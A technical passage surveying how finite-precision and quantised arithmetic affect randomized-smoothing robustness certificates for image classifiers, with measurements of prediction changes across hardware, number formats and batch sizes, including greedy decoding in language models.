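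Nobody can compute the true probability for a real network, so the certifier estimates it. It uses a small first sample to identify the leading class, then counts how often the network predicts that class in a second sample, often of 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a lower confidence limit p, which exceeds the true probability in at most 0.1% of cases. If p is not above 1/2, the certifier abstains.

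Suppose σ is 0.5 and A receives 90,000 of 100,000 votes. The lower limit is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. At distance 0.3, A would receive at least about 75% of the votes on average. A unanimous vote would raise the lower limit to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.91, the largest possible with this many samples at this noise level.

### The network as a black box

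The theorem holds whatever f's layers, weights or arithmetic. An FP16 or INT8 network is therefore just another base classifier, and its votes already include the effects of rounding and saturation. The result depends only on how often the FP16 network predicts A, so the certifier doesn't need a deviation bound like the one that kept Murray's method from certifying anything in FP16.

The base classifier may be random, so the theorem can cover a network whose order of summation varies from run to run. Voráček and Hein add the condition that each output be independent of earlier inputs and outputs. A quantised system that sets its activation scales from a whole batch of noisy copies would break this condition, because each vote would depend on the rest of the batch.

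Unlike the failure probability of a probabilistic rounding bound, that of a smoothing certificate does not grow with the number of inputs in the ball, because only the estimate of p at x is random. If that estimate is correct, the theorem covers the whole ball. With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten incorrect estimates on average.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, however, and guarantees nothing about a single run of f. The two can differ greatly in accuracy. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested a ResNet-50, trained with noise of σ = 1, on ImageNet images. A single run of f on the original image was correct for 9.6% of them, while g was correct for 48.8%.

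A deployed system therefore has to take a vote over noisy copies of the input for every prediction. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of copies affected abstention on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Their INT8 system abstained on 15% of images with 100 copies per image, 5% with 1,000 and 2% with 10,000.

### Noise that reveals the original image

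The theorem treats the network, including its arithmetic, as a black box, but it assumes exact Gaussian noise added in real arithmetic. Ordinary software generates and adds the noise in floating point.

Voráček and Hein illustrate the problem with a small format that has five significand bits. Its values are 0.25 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.125 apart between 2 and 4. If a pixel is 6.5, noise of −4.5 gives 2, and the next possible noise value, −4.25, gives 2.25. No noise value gives 2.125, although the format can represent it, so a noisy value of 2.125 proves that the original was not 6.5. The original could have been 0, because adding noise of 2.125 to 0 gives 2.125.

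A classifier can exploit this by subtracting a chosen value a from the noisy input, adding it back, and predicting class 1 if the result is unchanged. With a = 6.5, the input 2.25 is unchanged, but 2.125 becomes 2 because 2.125 − 6.5 rounds to −4.5.

Voráček and Hein ran this test on a single number with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of a passed, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 with a simple confidence bound and 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson. An input of 0 is 0.82 away from a, inside both radii, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed. The certificate was therefore false, because the smoothed classifier predicted class 0 at that input.

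The effect is stronger for images, where the classifier can apply the test to every pixel. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Voráček and Hein made a second version by brightening 512 randomly chosen pixel values by one grey level, which put it at a distance of less than 0.09 from the original. With σ = 1, the standard procedure certified the original at a radius of 3.81, but at most 20% of the second version's noisy copies passed the test.

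The noise distributions around two such similar images overlap almost completely in real arithmetic but can be nearly disjoint in floating point. Voráček and Hein found that even when each noisy pixel value has a 99% chance of being possible under both images, the chance that all 1,536 values are possible under both is only 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

They also built a two-class classifier that received certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images they tried, although each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest developer could combine this classifier with an ordinary network to produce false certificates on a known test set and normal predictions on all other images. The construction works in both FP32 and FP64, so higher precision alone does not solve the problem.

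These classifiers were designed to be malicious. For ordinary networks, Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between standard and sound certificates. Jin and colleagues earlier reported attacks on a smoothed classifier, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them and suspected that the apparent successes were due to chance in the sampling. Jin and colleagues also exploited the upward rounding of computed radii in linear classifiers, and such rounding can affect the smoothing radius too.

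### Exact noise for 8-bit images

One possible remedy is to round the noisy image to a coarse grid before passing it to the network, which removes the revealing low-order bits. This usually works in FP32. Voráček and Hein estimate that, with rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ and a grid step of about 10⁻², the error could change a pixel's rounded value about once in a million cases. About 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images would have no affected pixels.

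In FP16, errors of about 10⁻⁴ would affect roughly one pixel value in a hundred, so almost every noisy image would contain such errors. The noise generator remains a weak point even in FP32, because standard generators use floating-point operations to turn uniform random numbers into approximately Gaussian ones.

Voráček and Hein avoid both problems by drawing the rounded noise directly. For images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, the procedure is as follows:

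1. Define a new base classifier that first rounds each noisy pixel to a whole number and then runs the network. The smoothing theorem applies to this classifier because it allows any base classifier.
2. Calculate the probability of each rounded noise value. At σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, a pixel remains unchanged with a probability of about 0.6%.
3. Use high-precision arithmetic to convert these probabilities into a table of thresholds between 0 and 2⁶⁴.
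4. Draw a uniform random 64-bit integer for each pixel and find the two thresholds it lies between. They determine the noise value.
5. Add the noise to the pixel as an integer and clamp the result to a wide fixed range.

Integer addition is exact, and the same table works for every pixel value because shifting a Gaussian by a whole number shifts its rounded version by the same number. If a random integer falls exactly on a threshold, the correct noise value is uncertain, and the certifier counts that copy as a vote against the class. For 100,000 ImageNet-sized copies, the chance of this happening even once is less than four in a million. The only remaining assumption is that the random bits are fair.

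In the CIFAR-10 tests, the range in step 5 extends 1,530 grey levels beyond black and white, so an INT8 network would have to rescale or clamp its inputs. That could reduce accuracy, but the certificate would remain sound because the conversion is part of the base classifier.

The repair hardly changes the certified radii. With it, a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.25 correctly classified 60.0% of 500 CIFAR-10 test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, compared with 60.2% under standard smoothing. Across the three sets of CIFAR-10 models, the difference never exceeded one percentage point, and the repaired version sometimes had the higher figure.

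The cost in time depends on whether the certifier reuses noise:

| Seconds per image | Standard smoothing | Exact noise, reused | Exact noise, new for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Each certificate remains valid when the certifier reuses the same noise for every image, but the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky sample could affect many images.

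If an input x is not on an 8-bit grid, a certifier can round it to a nearby grid point, certify that point and subtract the distance between the two from the radius. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid step of 1/1,000, that distance is at most 0.028.

### Smoothing with integers only

The exact-noise method can supply inputs to any network but does not make the whole procedure run on integer hardware. Lin and colleagues designed their system, IntRS, for processors without a floating-point unit. It adds integer noise to the quantised image, runs an INT8 network of the kind Jacob and colleagues describe, and counts the votes. It then looks up the inverse distribution function in a precomputed table and returns the square of the radius to avoid computing a square root. Training still uses floating point, with simulated quantisation and the same kind of noise.

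The noise follows a discrete Gaussian distribution, in which an integer z has probability proportional to exp(−z²/2σ²). This differs slightly from a rounded Gaussian. The certificate covers only perturbations that stay on the input's grid, which is sufficient if the device accepts only quantised inputs.

Lin and colleagues compared IntRS with an FP32 network and with an INT8 network that received Gaussian noise generated in floating point. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, in percent:

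| σ | FP32 | IntRS | INT8 with floating-point noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 39 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 33 | 28 | 14 |

IntRS loses two to five points against FP32. Rounding the noisy image alone is unlikely to cause the much larger loss in the last column, since Voráček and Hein also round it and lose almost nothing. Lin and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy leaves out images on which the system abstains, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from other experiments.

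On a desktop processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 55.8 seconds with IntRS and 194.4 seconds in FP32, so IntRS was 3.5 times as fast. On Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs, IntRS was 5.4 times as fast. On an iPhone 11, the FP32 version took more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

The IntRS certificates may not be valid. Voráček and Hein could not verify the proof because it treats the inverse of a discrete distribution function as if it were continuous. If σ is one grid step, the probabilities 0.75 and 0.90 both have the inverse value 1, so the proof requires the same set to have two different probabilities. The numerical effect is probably small when σ spans dozens of grid steps, but the guarantee still needs a corrected proof. The exact-noise method avoids this problem because its theorem uses the continuous distribution.

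### Reusing a certificate after quantisation

Certifying a quantised network from scratch means collecting all the votes again. Ugare and colleagues reduce this work by measuring how often the original and quantised networks disagree. Let ζ be an upper limit on the probability that they predict different classes for the same noisy copy of x. Even if every disagreement takes a vote away from class A, the quantised network still predicts A with probability at least p − ζ. The certified radius becomes

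R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

This is the statistical counterpart of the rule that a margin must exceed 2D. It requires only a disagreement rate at x, which the certifier can estimate by sampling, rather than a proved limit on the deviation throughout the ball. If the estimates of p and ζ each have a 0.1% probability of failure, the combined probability is at most 0.2%.

In the earlier example, where p was 0.897, a ζ of 0.007 reduces the radius from 0.63 to 0.61. For the unanimous vote, the same ζ reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.23, because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. Ugare and colleagues therefore certify the quantised network directly when p is above 0.99 on CIFAR-10 or 0.995 on ImageNet.

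They estimated ζ from 1,000 noisy copies per image, and the averages for FP16, BFloat16 and INT8 all lay between 0.006 and 0.01. These values are weak evidence about which format is best. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit is about 0.007 even if the networks never disagree, so the true rates may be much lower. In all three formats, the smoothed classifiers' accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points below that of the FP32 version.

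The method saves time because estimating a rate close to zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near 1/2. For an INT8 ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it reached the same average certified radius in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91. On ImageNet, it saved only about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

The speedup also depended on the number format. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a million original samples and σ = 1, the method was 5.85 times as fast as certification from scratch for INT8 and 4.58 times as fast for FP16, but only 1.25 times as fast for BFloat16. BFloat16 may disagree with FP32 more often than the other formats do, which larger samples would reveal. Users who can draw more than about 70% of the original number of samples get larger radii by certifying from scratch.

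### Certified radii at four bits

Later work has extended smoothing to about four bits per value. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ARQ*, use reinforcement learning to choose a separate bit-width for the weights and activations of each layer, with the average certified radius as the reward. They compared the results with PACT, an existing method that uses the same bit-width throughout, on 500 ImageNet images with a million noisy copies each:

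| Network | σ | FP32 | ARQ | PACT, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.460 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.884 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.376 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.0 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.757 |

With ResNet-50, ARQ loses at most about 3% of the average radius. MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for phones, loses 8% to 16%. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to limited retraining after quantisation. The bit-width search took about 70 hours for each network.

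These results are far better than any the deterministic methods have achieved at four bits on networks of this size, but they may not apply directly to an integer device. The quantisation formula in *ARQ* multiplies each rounded value by its scale again, as in a floating-point simulation of an integer network. Yang and colleagues estimated running times on an integer accelerator from a table of layer timings. If the votes came from a simulation, the certificates cover the simulated network.

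To obtain a certificate for the device, a developer could collect the votes on the device or use ζ to bound how often the device and the simulation disagree. If they agreed on all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, ζ would be at most 0.00007 with 99.9% confidence. That bound would reduce a radius of 0.63 by about 0.0002, whereas disagreement on 1% of the copies would reduce it by about 0.03.

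## Observed changes of the predicted class on real hardware

Murray, Jia and Rinard, and others searched for inputs that break a certificate. Other researchers have run ordinary models on ordinary inputs and recorded the effects of changing only the hardware, software or number format.

### One network on 75 platforms

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers in TensorFlow on 64 CPU platforms and 11 GPU platforms. For a fixed model and input, the 75 platforms produced up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities. Each CPU platform always repeated its own result. No two GPUs shared a result, and 39 of 99 GPU outputs were not repeatable even on the same GPU.

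On CPUs, the main cause of the differences was SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once and so determine how the processor splits a sum into partial sums. The number of cores also matters, because a core with too little work cannot use the widest instructions. Nine processor families gave five different results with two cores each and three different results with 16 cores each.

On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. Just before the first inference, TensorFlow times each algorithm the GPU supports, once per layer, and keeps the fastest. Other traffic on the memory bus can change which algorithm is fastest. In 33 runs of one model on one GPU, TensorFlow chose six different sequences of algorithms, which led to four different outputs.

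The predicted class rarely changed on natural inputs, so test accuracy did not reveal the numerical differences between platforms. In two examples from slides by Schlögl and colleagues, the label changed only where the margin was tiny. Two Intel processors labelled one input "Shirt" with a probability of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. For another input, the Intel processors chose "Shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor chose "Coat" with 0.49999996. Earlier work by Schlögl and co-authors showed that a search can find inputs between the decision boundaries of two platforms.

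Schlögl and colleagues also cast one model to other number formats and ran it on a range of CPU platforms. They counted nine distinct outputs in FP32, four in FP64 and three in FP16. FP16's coarse grid would explain its low count, since two results that differ by much less than a grid step usually round to the same value. If a rounding threshold lies between them, however, they end up a full FP16 step apart. Fewer distinct outputs therefore do not mean smaller deviations, and this count is no reason to prefer FP16 for a certified network.

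Integer arithmetic reportedly eliminates the deviations, as expected, because integer addition is exact. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative way to achieve practically sound verification because its rounding error has a known bound.

### Class changes from reordered sums

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of summation order in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. Many GPU programs let parallel threads add their results to a shared total as soon as they finish, so the order of these atomic additions can change from run to run.

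The first test used a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and a test point exactly on the decision boundary, where the weighted sum is zero in real arithmetic. The sum was computed in every order that could change the result, and the results ranged from about −3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁹. The results of a thousand runs on an H100 GPU covered less than a third of that range.

As the input was moved away from the boundary in tiny steps, its class stopped changing in the real runs at a distance of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but some simulated order of operations could still change it up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. Repeating an inference a thousand times can therefore make an input look safe when an order that the GPU has not yet used would change its class.

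The absolute figures are surprisingly large for the stated format, FP64. If the inputs had unit variance, the γₙ bound would limit the error to about 10⁻¹³, so the inputs were probably much larger or the arithmetic less precise. The comparison between simulated and real orders does not depend on that scale.

The second test used graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as a set of linked research papers. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 100 of these models and ran each one 10,000 times, counting a node as misclassified if any run got it wrong. On average, the models classified 405 of 500 nodes correctly, both when the order of summation was fixed and when it varied as it ordinarily does.

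Running a matrix multiplication of a carefully chosen size on the same GPU changed the order of the additions and lowered the average slightly, to 403. On inputs that an ordinary attack had already moved towards the boundary, it lowered the average from 316 to 303. The paper gives the largest loss as 4.6%, but these counts show a loss of 2.6 percentage points. Shanmugavelu and colleagues warn that another workload on a shared cloud GPU could have the same effect by accident.

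### Greedy decoding in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit, so each step is a classification by argmax. The chosen token becomes part of the next input. One changed token can therefore alter everything that follows, and only the first difference between two outputs is direct evidence of rounding.

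Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is trained to reason at length. Over 90% of its answers to the MATH500 mathematics problems differed between settings in BFloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 settings for this model.

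| Format | Accuracy on AIME'24 (points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (points) | Answer length on MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFloat16 | 9.15 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 2,090 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 | 139 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, which exaggerates the variation in the first column. On MATH500, accuracy varied by only about one point in BFloat16 even though nearly all the answers differed somewhere.

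At the start of one divergence, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first setting and 0.0002 in the second. Neighbouring BFloat16 values between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could account for the change.

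For this model, the probability of the leading token varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S GPUs. Yuan and colleagues suggest explanations for these patterns but do not test them separately.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the GPU fixed and changed only the format, from BFloat16 to FP16. Across six models and three sets of problems, between 49% and 100% of prompts led to different outputs. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, so the change of format caused the differences.

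The paper examines TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, most closely. Its outputs diverged on 59 of 100 school-level mathematics problems. In 30 of these, the top two logits were exactly tied in BFloat16 where the divergence began, so the median gap there was zero, though the paper also gives it as about 10⁻⁵. At comparable steps in outputs that agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. Rounding finished logits to a coarse grid creates such ties, as in the earlier example with two logits near 10.

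The size of the rounding error, by contrast, did not predict which outputs would diverge. In the last layer before the logits, the two formats differed by an average distance of 1.02 for the diverging prompts and 1.14 for the others. Typical errors in the logits were about 0.026, which can change the output when the top two logits are nearly tied but not when they are 5.9 apart.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

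Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 mathematics problems in BFloat16 and 28 in FP16. It solved nine of the problems only in BFloat16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 answers switched between right and wrong.

How often answers change depends heavily on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems when prompted in its usual format, and 2% of its answers changed. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in both numerical formats for 26.2% of the problems, but the two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%.

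There is less evidence of this kind for integer formats. Giacobbe and colleagues tested networks on 244 digits. The 8-bit network classified six fewer correctly than the original, so at least six predictions (2.5%) changed. At 10 bits, at least two changed. More may have changed in both cases, because the totals do not show changes that cancelled out.

Ugare and colleagues found upper limits of a similar size for disagreement on noisy copies, at most 1% on average for INT8. Neither experiment included a 4-bit network, whose larger quantisation steps should cause more changes of the predicted class.

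Du and colleagues estimate that running every linear layer of TinyLlama in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, instead of BFloat16 moves the last hidden state by about 45% of its length. Their estimate for BFloat16 against FP16 is 0.4%, and the measured value was about 1%. Even if the FP8 estimate is off by a similar factor, a deviation of that size could change the predicted class when the margin is much larger than a near-tie.

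### What a changed prediction says about a certificate

These language models had no robustness certificates, so their changed tokens do not refute any. A certificate compares many inputs within the same computing environment, but each of these measurements compared a single input across two environments.

If a classifier assigns an input x different classes on two platforms, at least one platform must disagree with the real-arithmetic network, and a real-arithmetic certificate for x is then false on that platform. However, such an input has a small margin, so a conservative certifier would usually have rejected it unless the radius was very small.

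The greater danger is an input with a large margin at x but almost none at some other point in the ball. Running the network at x on many platforms does not test that point. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, a 2026 study of medical image models, describes a numerical difference as harmless while the margin is large. This is true of the image tested but may not hold for its neighbours.

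Testing on real hardware is a good way to estimate how often predictions change in normal use. If 10,000 independent test inputs keep their class on a new platform, the true rate of change is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it does not apply to inputs that an attacker chooses from the certified ball.

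### Batch-invariant kernels and FP32 computation

A language-model service usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size determines how a kernel, the program that runs an operation on the GPU, splits its sums. So the same prompt can give different answers depending on how many other people are using the service.

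This differs from the race between threads in the graph networks. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BFloat16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results each time. Willison (2025) quotes its observation that a typical language model uses no atomic additions when processing an input.

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a standard system gave 80 different answers when it ran one prompt 1,000 times, and the same system with these kernels gave the same answer every time. The kernels' results still depend on the type of GPU.

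FP32 computation makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BFloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BFloat16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings.

However, LayerCast does not fix the order of summation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested LayerCast's matrix multiplications on seven matrix shapes and three GPU types. No shape gave bitwise identical results on all three GPUs. Their own system, ReproFuse, chooses the summation order from matrix shape alone and gave identical results in every case. It covers only the linear layers, so attention and normalisation may still vary between GPUs.

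Du and colleagues recompute the logits in FP32 only when the top two are less than 0.001 apart, which happens at about 1% of steps. With TinyLlama, this raised the number of mathematics prompts with the same output in BFloat16 and FP16 from 41 to 63 out of 100. Recomputing the logits at every step gave only 60, because it also changed some choices that had previously agreed. The benefit disappeared for batches of eight or more.

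| Remedy | Effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant BFloat16 kernels | same result for every batch size on one type of GPU | matrix multiplication about 20% slower |
| Full FP32 | few changed tokens | twice the memory and time of BFloat16 |
| LayerCast | few changed tokens | 34% less memory than full FP32 |
| ReproFuse | identical linear layers on three types of GPU | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |
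| FP32 logits at near-ties only | more agreement between BFloat16 and FP16 | under 4% more time per request |

One copy of TinyLlama had its weights stored in BFloat16 and the other in FP16, and 12 of the 100 outputs still differed when all arithmetic was done in FP32. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the rounding of the weights. As after any cast, the two copies are different networks, and more precise arithmetic cannot make them the same.

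A batch-invariant BFloat16 network makes the same rounding errors every time, but those errors may still invalidate a certificate proved in real arithmetic. Its fixed order of operations does give a verifier a definite function to analyse, which removes the difficulty that Szász and colleagues identified with random orders. FP32 computation is more accurate, which reduces the deviation bound D, so more existing certificates have enough slack to remain valid.

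### Hardware details that a certificate must name

The name of a number format leaves out much of the arithmetic, and even "FP32" can be misleading in the layer with 1,024 inputs, where the accumulation format made the largest difference. Cooper and colleagues explain that recent NVIDIA GPUs typically perform FP32 matrix multiplication in TF32, which first rounds the inputs to about the precision of FP16. Rounding that layer's weights and activations to TF32 would raise the total rounding term from about 0.002 to 0.042. The certificate with a slack of 0.1 would still hold, but one with a slack of 0.01 would not. Developers can switch TF32 off, though Cooper and colleagues warn that PyTorch's setting does not affect kernels written in Triton, a common language for GPU programs.

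NVIDIA's tensor cores, which carry out these matrix multiplications, cut off low-order bits when they align numbers for addition, whereas the standard model assumes rounding to nearest. Cutting off bits always moves a value towards zero, so the errors accumulate when the products share a sign. The probabilistic bounds assume zero-mean errors, and that assumption then fails. NVIDIA does not document the details, which differ between GPU generations, so a certificate must either name the generation or use an error bound that covers all of them.

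A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once at the end. Take a = 1 + 2⁻¹², whose square is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. If a program squares a in FP32 and then subtracts 1 + 2⁻¹¹, rounding drops the last term of the square and the result is 0. A fused operation returns 2⁻²⁴. The γₙ bound covers both results, because fusing only removes roundings. A verifier that models the program bit by bit must use the same operation as the hardware.

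TensorFlow replaces results very close to zero with zero (flush-to-zero) in FP32 but not in FP16, so a certificate has to specify both the software and how it handles such results in the format used.

**Kernel selection.** A library may switch to another algorithm, such as Winograd, which Murray's proof does not cover. TensorFlow has a setting that makes it use the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, but Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different algorithms. Tuning can also change the order of summation within one algorithm. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search on three types of GPU, it chose the same kernel configuration for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine. A certificate that relies on a particular order therefore has to record the kernel configuration,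 because the GPU name and library version do not determine it.
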